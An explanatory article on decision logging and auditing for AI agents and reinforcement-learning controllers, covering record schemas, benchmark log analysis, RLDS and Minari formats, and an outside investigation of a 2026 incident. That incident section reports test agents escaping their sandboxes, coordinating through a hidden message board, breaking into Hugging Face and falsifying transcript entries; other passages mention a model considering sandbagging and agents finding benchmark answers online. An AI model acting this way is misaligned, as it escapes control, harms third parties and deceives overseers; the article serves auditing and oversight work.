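# Common logging formats for auditing the decisions of AI agents and reinforcement-learning controllers

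## What a decision record is and who uses it

A decision record is the stored entry for one step taken by an AI system that acts repeatedly. It contains what the system observed, what it did and what happened next. These records matter most when no person watches each step, because anyone who later wants to check the system's conduct has little other evidence. Many formats exist, and some laws now require operators to keep logs. Most decision records come from reinforcement-learning controllers and language-model agents. The records of these two kinds of system differ because the systems come from different engineering traditions.

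### Controllers, agents and their steps

A controller is a system that chooses its actions with a policy learned through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to increase its reward. The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps the system's observations to an action or to probabilities over actions.

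*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind and Google tested with the equipment company Trane on the cooling plants of a university and a large commercial building. Every five minutes, the controller read 50 sensor values, such as temperatures and water flow, and issued 12 settings, including target temperatures and on/off commands. To choose the settings, it sampled about 100,000 permitted actions, predicted the energy use of each, and discarded those likely to push the plant outside its limits. It then usually took the action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertain predictions, and occasionally tried another to learn from it. The reward was the negative of the energy consumed in those five minutes. Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.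 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this work as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment, though *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a later deployment in a working data centre with savings of 14–21%.

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and act on the results. A tool call is a structured request to run a program or an outside service, for example to search a database or send an email. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, executes its tool calls and enforces limits. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the model produces text, the text usually triggers a tool call, and the result goes back into the model's input. The text often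 includes a reasoning trace, which the model writes for itself before it answers or acts. A loop can run for a handful of steps or for thousands.

The meaning of "agent" varies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also applies the word to reinforcement-learning systems that interact extensively with the real world. When studying logs, it helps to distinguish "agent" from "controller".

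The remaining vocabulary fits both kinds of system. A step is one cycle of observing, choosing an action and receiving the result. A run is one execution from start to stop (reinforcement-learning sources call it an episode), and the ordered steps of a run form its trajectory. Luo and colleagues write a trajectory as

τ = ⟨s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, … , s_N⟩

where s is the state that the sensors report, a the action, r the reward, and the subscript counts the steps. An agent's trajectory alternates in the same way between what comes in and what goes out, but normally without the r. Its run ends when the model submits an answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A cooling plant has no such natural end, so its engineers have to choose where one run stops and the next begins.

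### Two records side by side

Both records in this table are invented examples. The first comes from a cooling controller that sets a fan speed, and the second comes from a customer-service agent that issues a refund.

| Field | Cooling controller (invented) | Refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Plant 7, 4 June, step 169 | Chat 5512, step 4 |
| Time | 14:05:00 | 14:05:12 |
| Version | Policy retrained on 3 June | Model M-2, harness 1.8 |
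| Observed | Outdoor air 31 °C; tower water 28.4 °C; cooling load 410 tons; 47 other readings | Order 8841: two lamps at €32 each; the customer writes that one arrived broken |
| Action requested | Tower fan to 80% of full speed | Tool call "issue refund": order 8841, €64 |
| Action carried out | Tower fan to 75%, after a safety check | Refund of €64 |
| Result | Tower water 27.9 °C at 14:10 | Payment service replies "accepted" |
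| Action probability | 0.95 | None |
| Reward | −24 (kilowatt-hours used, sign reversed) | None |
| Prompt | None | Company instructions: refund damaged goods; ask a manager above €100 |
| Reasoning trace | None | "The customer reports damage. The total is €64, below the limit, so I can refund it." |

The rows from the run number down to the result correspond, although part of the resemblance is only in the labels. The controller's observation is a fixed list of numbers, each with a unit, and software can compare one step with the next. The agent's observation is text of any length. It reaches the model in the same input as the company's instructions, so the division between "observed" and "prompt" is a convention.

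The table has separate rows for the requested action and the executed action because the two can differ. In the system that Luo and colleagues describe, the building's management software checks each action and may change it before the equipment receives it. A harness can likewise block a tool call. Anyone who reads only the requested action may therefore blame a controller for a fan speed the plant never used. The cooling trials also alternated daily between the learned policy and Trane's older rule-based program, so a log of the plant's settings needs to include which one was in control.

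The last four rows each apply to only one of the two kinds of system. Reward is part of reinforcement learning, and a company that deploys a refund agent does not usually score each refund as it happens. A controller's log should also include the action probability, the probability with which the policy chose the action it took, because researchers use it to estimate how a different policy would have performed. The prompt and the reasoning trace exist only where a language model chooses the action. The nearest equivalent in the cooling system is its set of 25 forecasts for every candidate action, one for energy and 24 for the plant's limits. An operator could store these forecasts, but they do not explain the choice in words.

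The refund in the example is wrong. One of the two lamps arrived broken, so the company owed €32, but the agent refunded the whole order. Kirgis and colleagues list similar real cases from published benchmark logs, in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. If the record contained only the action and the result, the refund would look normal, because it was below the limit and the payment service accepted it. A reader can spot the mistake by comparing the amount with what the agent had observed.

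### The case for keeping activity logs

Chan and colleagues made an early case for keeping such records systematically. They examined three ways for regulators and others to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers attached to an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Their activity logs record certain inputs and outputs of an agent, and may also record changes to the agent itself, such as updates to its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). After an incident, investigators could use the log to trace the harm to its source and link the agent's behaviour to a particular user's choices.

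Chan and colleagues left the level of detail open in their proposal. At the least detailed level, the deployer (the company that operates the agent and serves it to users) would keep only summaries or a sample of the agent's behaviour. At the most detailed level, a regulator could require the deployer to record everything the agent does, especially in high-risk settings. More detailed logs are more useful, but they cost more, take more expertise to read and expose more private information. They offered these levels as options and did not call for their immediate adoption. They also noted that when a person downloads an agent and runs it on private hardware, there is no deployer to keep the log.

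Guidance on managing agents has since made this idea a principle called auditability. It requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. The agent's developer builds logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the model rejected. The deployer protects the log against tampering and sets up alerts. Where several agents work together, the party that runs the coordinating software keeps the trail coherent across agents. A detailed log is enough to reconstruct a decision, but verifying it also requires something to check the log against.

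### Capture, schema, storage and access

Four parts of logging can fail separately, though discussions often conflate them. The first is capture, which is whether an event is recorded at all. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a capture failure in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness refused the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor its own refusal. Refusals, for this or one other reason, occurred in 19 of the 28 runs with one vendor's model. A better log format would not have helped, because the harness never wrote these events to the file.

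A schema is the agreed set of names, types and meanings for the fields in a record. It may describe a whole step or a span, which is a timed record of one operation linked to the operation that started it. If a schema has a field for a tool's name but none for its arguments, the record will show that the invented agent issued a refund but not that the refund was €64. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found a similar omission in a September 2026 draft internet standard for agent identity. The draft's minimum audit fields cover the action an agent requested but not arguments such as the recipient of an email.

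Storage concerns where the records are kept, for how long, and who could change or lose them. Chan and colleagues note that harm from an agent may appear only after the agent has stopped running, in which case the logs have to be kept after that point, possibly for a long time. A system can also capture messages without storing them. For example, a filter can inspect each message, block the harmful ones and keep no copy, and some cloud companies already sold language-model services on roughly those terms in 2024.

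Access concerns who may read the records an operator has stored. Chan and colleagues divide it into granularity and quantity. Granularity ranges from summary statistics, to individual records without users' names, to records that identify people. Quantity ranges from the complete archive, to approved searches, to specified records for which the reader must show a compelling reason. An investigator cannot use the records if the operator refuses access, however complete, well structured and safely stored they are.

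### Who reads the records

Engineers read decision records to debug. Dai and colleagues measured how much the records help by running five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks and giving the results to three AI models. The models identified the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs when they had the record, but in at most 17% when they had only the final code. Engineers can also tolerate gaps in the records because they can usually run the program again.

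Operators watch for trouble while the system runs, and need current signals more than full histories. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for the liquid cooling of data centres, includes a plan for a "shadow mode" in which a new controller reads live sensor data and computes its actions but only logs them. Operators then compare the logged actions with those of the existing control system, at no risk to the plant.

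Researchers who train models use the log as training data. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling model every day on all the data collected so far, and a month of operation yielded around 10,000 examples. Other researchers use logs to test whether a benchmark measures what it should. Kirgis and colleagues examined the runs of 13 models on 50 simulated airline-service tasks and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the tasks. Without those 25, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

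An external auditor is a person or body that checks the system's conduct from evidence and is not part of the developer or the operator. The auditor of the refund agent might check whether every refund in June followed the company's rules. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, say that such an auditor needs the origin of the records, the version of the rules in force, the permissions and the retained decisions. They add two other audiences, users and people affected by an action they did not request, and argue that one trace rarely serves everybody. A full trajectory can expose private data, while a summary can omit evidence needed for a complaint. They propose a separate view for each audience, with all views tied to the same action identifier.

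A log that satisfies engineers, operators and researchers can still be of little use to an auditor, mainly because of who writes it. Dai and colleagues inspected sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness writes the record. An engineer who wrote or chose the harness can accept this, but an auditor is called in because somebody doubts the operator's account, and the log is part of that account. Careful reading does not reliably reveal tampering. When the team altered 115 records in one place each, the best reader noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered originals. A human panel, with three people per record, caught 37%. The alterations were careful, so clumsy ones might be easier to catch, but an operator with something to hide would presumably be careful too.

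Missing entries can also matter more to an auditor than to a researcher. A researcher who loses one step out of 10,000 has lost almost nothing, but that step may be the one refund the auditor is looking for. Zhao explains that if the operator's records would be the same whether or not an extra, unapproved action took place, no sound method can conclude from them that every action was approved. A hash chain, which uses fingerprints to link each entry to the one before, exposes later edits to a log but cannot recover an event that nobody recorded.

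A record's content may also be inadequate. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log for one message contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, which would be enough for an engineer who wanted to know why the message went out. But the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. The confirmation shows only that someone's account produced a click, which is not enough to meet the firm's rule.

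A self-reported log can be evidence against the party that wrote it, so *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) goes a little too far when it calls an audit that rests on such logs "a narrative, not evidence". If the refund agent's own log shows €64 paid on a €32 claim, the company can hardly object to its use. But the log is weak proof that nothing else went wrong. For that, the auditor needs a record from someone else, and Chan and colleagues had already suggested the tool's provider, which receives every request to its service. In the refund case this is the payment company. Its list of June refunds would show whether the agent's log had left any out, but would not show how many lamps were broken.

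## What auditors need to establish from the records

An auditor starts with either a claim to check, such as "every refund in June followed the company's rules", or a harm to explain. In both cases, the auditor needs to establish what the system observed, what it did, on whose authority it acted, which version was running, what happened afterward, and whether the record is complete. A field belongs in the decision record if an auditor needs it to establish any of these.

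### From questions to fields

The last column of the table returns to the invented refund agent, which paid back €64 when only one €32 lamp had arrived broken.

| Question | Fields that answer it | What the refund auditor could not tell without them |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system observe? | The full input at that step: instructions, messages and tool results, or sensor values with their units | Whether the customer reported one broken lamp or two |
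| What did it do? | The action requested, with all its arguments; the action carried out; the time of each | How much the agent refunded, and whether the harness changed the amount |
| On whose authority? | The run's own identity; the source of each instruction; the permissions in force; any approval and who gave it | Whether the refund needed a manager's consent, and whether a manager gave it |
| Which version acted? | Identifiers for the model or policy, the harness, the standing instructions and the set of tools | Whether the agent that made the mistake is still in service |
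| What followed? | The tool's reply; the later state of whatever the action changed; for a controller, the reward | Whether the money reached the customer |
| Is the record whole? | Step numbers; entries for every start, stop and interruption; a count from an independent party | Whether the log omits other refunds |

The harness can easily record what the agent observed and did, because every input and tool call passes through it. Recording who authorized an action is harder. The harness can identify the account that started the run, but the permission may come from a separate system, as in Zhao's example of the email that a person had supposedly approved. An instruction can also come from a source with no right to give one, such as a web page or another agent, so the record must include the source of each input as well as its text.

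Recording the version in use matters most for systems that change often. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller every day, so an auditor who questions one day's settings needs the weights used that day. An agent has several parts that can change separately, and new company instructions can change its behavior as much as a new model can.

Consequences often appear after the run has ended. A complaint about a refund may arrive weeks later in another system, and the auditor can connect it to the right step only if both records contain the same order or payment number.

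Auditors need to check the whole set of records for completeness, because no field in a single entry can establish it. If steps are numbered consecutively, a gap shows that somebody has removed an entry from the middle. To detect an action that the harness never numbered, auditors need an outside count, such as the payment company's list.

Some evidence does not fit in a per-step record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, such as the model's training data; contextual factors, such as hostile instructions hidden in something the agent reads; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding the user's request. They argue that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used to tell these causes apart. An activity log can expose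 a hidden instruction and often a misunderstanding, but it will not contain the training data. Public incident reports also tend to lack sensitive evidence such as reasoning traces and browsing history. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend which information developers and deployers should retain and give investigators on request.

### Checking a benchmark score

Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar list from a narrower problem, whether to believe an agent's benchmark score. They divide the records an evaluator should keep into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task, constraints, standing instructions, available tools and stopping conditions. The execution is the loop of model replies, tool calls, results and error messages. The outputs are the final submission and its grading, including what the grader received, the rubric it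 applied and its decision.

An agent's inputs come from the benchmark's makers, the harness's developers and the model's provider, so establishing what the agent saw can take some work. The log should also include grading, because graders make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in a benchmark called HCAST that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Kirgis and colleagues name three threats to the inferences a company makes when it deploys an agent because of its score. The first, to internal validity, is that the score may misstate the agent's ability. For example, agents in hacking exercises have found the answers on blogs instead of breaking into the target. The second, to external validity, is that ability on the test may not carry over to real work. Software maintainers would not have accepted about half of the code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench,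 a programming benchmark. The third, to safety evaluation, is that a good score can hide dangerous conduct during the task. In its reasoning trace, OpenAI's model o3 considered underperforming on a capability test before it answered honestly, and its final answer gave no sign of this.

These problems require different parts of the log. An evaluator may need only the record of the execution to tell whether an agent showed skill in a failed run. To decide whether the agent cheated, the evaluator also needs the full instructions, because cheating depends on what the task allowed.

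Their study of simulated airline service illustrates how much depends on the inputs. In the benchmark, τ-Bench Airline, the agent talks with a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a policy document. Kirgis and colleagues scored each model by pass^5, the probability that an agent solves a task in all of five attempts. If an agent makes nᵢ attempts at task i and cᵢ of them succeed, the estimate over T tasks is

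pass^5 = (1/T) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task scores only 56/252 on it, or 22%, so the measure punishes unreliability heavily.

The researchers looked for faulty tasks among those with success rates below 5% across all agents and those on which more capable models failed relatively often. Two AI models then judged whether each result deserved to pass. They received the full prompt, log, submission and reference answer, but not the official verdict. The researchers then checked each task by hand. Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine were inconsistent with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

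Removing those 25 tasks, exactly half of the benchmark, nearly doubled the average score. The average on the removed tasks must therefore have been close to zero, at about 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks that nearly every agent fails would have had a similar effect, so auditors can't tell from the increase alone whether the tasks were faulty or merely hard. The researchers could judge that only because they had the policy document and the reference answers. Another team had already found many of the same faults, which makes the diagnosis more credible.

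In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for an exception to the policy. Kirgis and colleagues then counted how often each agent gave in on these tasks and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but an airline that chose between the two models by pass^5 score would have missed this large difference.

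### An outside investigation of a real incident

Benchmark records are fairly easy to audit because the evaluator knows the task and can usually run it again. Records from an incident in July 2026 were much harder to work with. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an improvised message board inside a shared software-package service. About 700 of them joined the attack.

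The three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days instead of the planned two, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and colleagues took no fee but used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, could remove non-public information from the published text, and limited verbatim excerpts from reasoning traces to thirty.

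The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models acted, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. Several of these match the table above. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope.

The evidence came mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Each transcript contains the trajectory of one run with its reasoning traces, and many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

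#### How OpenAI selected the transcripts

On the first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet address, and later estimated that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected these by a simpler rule, taking the benchmark runs between 7 and 13 July whose text contained the message board's location.

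The change of rule altered the findings. The investigators remained very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was when they had only the smaller set. With the larger set, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and establish the order of the agents' large joint projects. They also learned that over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The cases they found were minor, but they could not rule out others.

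#### Missing times

The transcripts had approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not feasibly restore these within the limits of time and computing power. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the rest. If the agent saw time t₁ at message m₁ and time t₂ at message m₂, then a message m between them gets the time

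t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (m − m₁) / (m₂ − m₁)

The formula treats every message as equally long, so one slow command distorts the estimates around it.

As a test, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes of the true time, but the worst was about nine hours off. The known times cluster together, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches with few of them. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. Ten of these had interpolated times, which were correct to within a few minutes.

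Timing errors of a few minutes hardly affect a history of several days, but they matter when an investigator asks who did something first. In one case, several agents appeared to have developed a technique before the agent whose version spread, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the reconstructed times were wrong.

#### How much of the activity the transcripts contained

To estimate how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The model found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the likely agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's computing environment had erased recent entries. It could not trace the remaining message. They concluded that the agents in their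 set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it.

The sample is small, so tracing 99 of 100 messages is statistically compatible with a true share slightly below 95%. More fundamentally, the sample came from the board, so the estimate could not include actions that left no message there. The selection rule also excluded any agent that never used the board. The investigators found agents exchanging files through other services, although they believe this was a small minority of the communication.

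#### AI analysts and their cost

Nobody could have read all of this in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched all the transcripts twelve times, once for each of twelve kinds of behaviour, and wrote well over a thousand pages. This used about $400,000 of model credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them access without the filters that had at first hindered work on hacking material.

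This dependence on AI analysts is probably the weakest part of the investigation. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One described an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's software without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

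Kirgis and colleagues had argued that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader, because reading a fixed text for one specific behaviour is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. The investigation only partly supports this. Narrow searches produced most of the usable counts, including the figure of 700 attackers, but a search for deception missed the falsified entries. These were found only in follow-up work and then received their own search. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

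### The same attack from the victim's side

Hugging Face investigated the attack using its own records, before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company ran AI analysts over more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. When it published the disclosure, Hugging Face still did not know which model had powered the attack, and OpenAI informed it only on 20 July.

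Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. It took the actions from logs on an outside computer that the agents had taken over as a base, and matched them with its own platform's logs. It had retrieved the outside logs while stopping the intrusion, so the reconstruction depended on evidence that the attackers happened to leave accessible.

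Hugging Face was better able to establish what happened next. It determined that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark, and had not affected other public models or datasets. Wijk and colleagues relied partly on Hugging Face's timeline for the technical details of the break-in because OpenAI's transcripts contained only what the agents had sent and received.

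Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the reasoning traces and messages, concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many already believed their tasks were impossible. Reasoning traces are imperfect evidence of motive, but Hugging Face had none, and a stolen dataset looks the same in a server log whichever motive is correct.

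Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could easily tell which agent had acted. Hugging Face's summary refers to a single agent, but Wijk and colleagues counted about 700. The agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, so a platform log that identified requests by credential would have attributed them to those users. At OpenAI, many test workloads shared one credential for the package service until the company removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, according to its August 2026 technical report. Wijk and colleagues worked with the names that agents gave themselves on the board, and at first were not sure that each name belonged to one agent.

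It was also hard to establish whose instructions the agents were following. OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target. Other agents then posted requests and assignments on the board, which the agents may have taken as instructions. Nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received assignments, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. An auditor with only the original instructions would know that these agents broke the rules, but not which agent had asked them to.

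Accounts based on the same company's records can also disagree. Wijk and colleagues report that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI puts the number at 14. The two figures may count different things, but a reader would need the underlying entry to check.

### Which failures a common schema would have cured

The missing times are the clearest failure that a common schema would have prevented. OpenAI could look up exact times for 20 actions, which suggests that some system had stored them separately from the transcripts. If a schema had required a time for every action, the investigators would not have had to reconstruct the times, which introduced errors. Requiring an entry for each reset or early stop would also have shown where the gaps were, although it would not have restored what was missing.

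A schema would have helped less with identifying agents. It can require a field for the agent that made a request, but that field can distinguish agents only if the operator gives them separate identities. If a thousand agents share one credential, their log entries will all contain the same value in that field, even if they are correctly formatted.

The volume of material would still have been a problem. Uniform fields make entries easier to sort and filter, and the investigators would not have needed to write their own rules to classify messages. But most of the content was free text whose meaning depended on long stretches of context, so a person or a model would still have had to read it.

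The investigators' access depended on OpenAI's choices. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data but said they could proceed without it, and OpenAI preferred to continue with the data they already had. OpenAI offered a more complete set on 12 August. It had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that had driven most of the attack, so the investigators could not query the model or test their explanations by putting it in the same situation again.

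A false log entry can have a valid time, a known tool and arguments of the right type, and so satisfy every rule of a schema. To detect false entries, an auditor needs a second record that the agent could not alter.

Any per-step format would also have left out the system factors that Ezell and colleagues describe. According to OpenAI, the research model had been in training while agents already had an unintended message board and internet access. This may help explain why its agents turned to a message board so readily in July. The transcripts of the July runs do not contain that history, and the investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training.

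A better record would not have changed how OpenAI's staff responded to the warnings they had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents in the same benchmark, which were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. On 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face attack had ended, OpenAI detected the activity that led it to discover the attack.

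## How reinforcement-learning controllers are logged

Engineers often train controllers on old logs because trial and error on working equipment is expensive and can be unsafe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives this reason for training the commercial cooling controller on stored data. A log is useful for training only if its readers agree on what each entry means, so researchers have developed shared formats. These formats contain much of what an auditor needs, but several fields an audit depends on are optional or absent.

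### The step record in RLDS and Minari

A standard step record contains an observation, an action, a reward and flags that mark where a run starts or stops. *RLDS* (Ramos, Girgin and colleagues, 2021) describes a format of this kind developed at Google. At the time, many public datasets contained state-action pairs without their order in time. Among datasets that kept the order, the definition of a step or an episode sometimes differed.

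*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer format from the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used reinforcement-learning software. The format's episode structure draws heavily on RLDS, and the main practical difference is that Minari does not depend on Google's TensorFlow software. The paper also describes a public collection of 338 datasets with about 55 million steps.

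| Content | RLDS | Minari |
|---|---|---|
| What the system observed | observation | observations |
| What it did | action | actions |
| The score for that action | reward | rewards |
| How much later rewards count | discount | No default field |
| Start of a run | is_first | No flag; each run is a separate object with its own number |
| End of a run | is_last | A termination or truncation flag |
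| Why it ended | is_terminal: true if the run reached a natural end | terminations for natural ends, truncations for cut-offs |
| Anything else | Free metadata for the step, run or dataset | Optional "infos" for steps; metadata for the run or dataset |

The discount, usually written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further ahead they lie.

RLDS stores each reward in the same entry as the action that produced it. Other datasets store it in the next entry, with the resulting observation, and RLDS includes tools to convert between the two arrangements. An auditor who mistakes the second arrangement for the first will assign each action the reward from the previous one. The last entry of an RLDS run contains only an observation, because no action followed it, so any action value displayed there is filler.

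Training pipelines also reshape the data. In one example from Ramos and colleagues, a pipeline for imitation learning adds an artificial step after the natural end of a run, fills it with zeros and clears the flags that marked the end. This helps the learning algorithm, but an auditor reading the reshaped file would see commands that nobody issued. Auditors should therefore ask for the data as the system first recorded it, which Ramos and colleagues recommend storing without loss.

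Minari has twelve default fields that describe a dataset as a whole. They include the permitted observations and actions, the environment, the authors, a link to the code, the algorithm that produced the data, and the software needed to load the environment. Only the dataset's identifier and its counts of episodes and steps are mandatory, so a valid Minari file can omit the name of the algorithm that made the decisions.

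Minari's recording tool also stores a seed for each run, the number that fixes the simulator's random starting conditions. With the seed, the software versions and the same policy, a researcher can reproduce the run. Younis and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on how well the dataset's creator documented it, and that Minari cannot make an unpredictable simulator predictable. They also say that the format is poorly suited to open-ended tasks, which include cooling a building, because it stores and reads data by episode.

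Minari is also flexible enough to store browsing sessions as well as simulated robot movements. Younis and colleagues converted 969 demonstrations of people using websites into Minari format, with text as both observation and action and no reward.

### Runs that end and runs that are cut off

A run can end because the task is over or because recording stopped. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) calls the first case termination and the second truncation. Gymnasium is a standard software interface between a learning program and its environment, and its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two cases. Termination depends on the state the system has reached, such as a robot having fallen over. Truncation comes from a time limit. In the cooling trials of Luo and colleagues, the learned policy alternated daily with an older program, so each handover truncated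 a run while the plant kept operating.

The difference matters because a learning algorithm needs to estimate the value of a state, which is the expected sum of discounted future rewards. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for updating that estimate after a step with reward r that leads to state s′:

y = r, if the run terminated
y = r + γ v(s′), otherwise, including when a time limit cut the run off

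Here v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. Suppose that a cooling plant uses 24 kilowatt-hours in every step, so each reward is −24, and that γ is 0.9. If the plant runs indefinitely, the value of any state is −24/(1 − 0.9) = −240. Now suppose that the log file closes at midnight. If the last step has the flag for a cut-off, its value is

−24 + 0.9 × (−240) = −240

which is correct, since nothing about the plant has changed. If the last step has the flag for a natural end, its value is −24, and the plant seems to cost a tenth as much just before midnight as it does at noon. The error then spreads backwards. The step before gets −24 + 0.9 × (−24) = −45.6, and the one before that about −65. A policy trained on this log would learn to favour whatever conditions the plant tends to be in late in the evening. An auditor who used these values to compare two policies would favour the one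 whose log had more false endings.

It is also a mistake to flag a real ending as a cut-off. If the building closed for good at midnight, a cut-off flag would assign later energy use to the last step, even though there would be none.

Pardo and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation of Hopper, a one-legged robot that learns to jump forward. When the robot was given the time remaining and had to cover as much distance as possible, it threw itself forward at the end and would have fallen had the run continued. When the training program treated time limits as cut-offs, a robot trained in runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking robots, reports similar gains and adds that researchers often overlook the choice of how to treat time limits or leave it undocumented.

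An analyst needs the final observation of an interrupted run to calculate the value after the cut-off. Software that stores many runs one after another can easily lose this observation, because the next entry belongs to a different run. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes software for fast training, therefore requires a separately supplied continuation value at each cut-off. RLDS stores the final observation in a run's last entry, which contains nothing else.

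Termination and truncation flags are enough for training, but an auditor also needs to know who or what stopped the run. A scheduled handover, a crashed logging program and an operator taking over because the water was too warm could all produce the same truncation flag, even though the operator's intervention may be the most important event in the log.

### What an audit needs beyond the training record

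Neither RLDS nor Minari has a default field for the time of a step, the probability of the action or the version of the policy. Operators can put all of these in the metadata, but a file without them is still valid. Ramos and colleagues mention the policy's weights and the network's raw outputs as examples of metadata. If the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, an analyst can usually calculate the probabilities from those outputs.

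Minari has no default field for the policy version. The closest is the algorithm name, which applies to a whole dataset and would not distinguish Monday's cooling policy from Tuesday's if both came from the same training method. The operator therefore has to add a version identifier to the metadata of each step or run.

**Requested and executed actions.** RLDS defines its action field as the action applied to the current observation. If a safety filter changes the action, the version logged depends on where the engineer places the recorder. EnvLogger, the recording tool that accompanies RLDS, records what passes between the policy and its environment. The log will therefore contain the action the policy requested if the filter is part of the environment, but the altered action if the filter comes before the recorder. An auditor needs both actions and the reason for any change, because the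 executed actions alone may not reveal that a policy constantly requested dangerous settings.

A reward is often the sum of several terms. If a plant's reward subtracts the energy used and a penalty for overheated water, a reward of −24 could mean 24 kilowatt-hours and no penalty, or 14 kilowatt-hours and a penalty of 10. Training needs only the sum, but an auditor checking whether the plant stayed within its temperature limit needs each term and its weight, which engineers may change.

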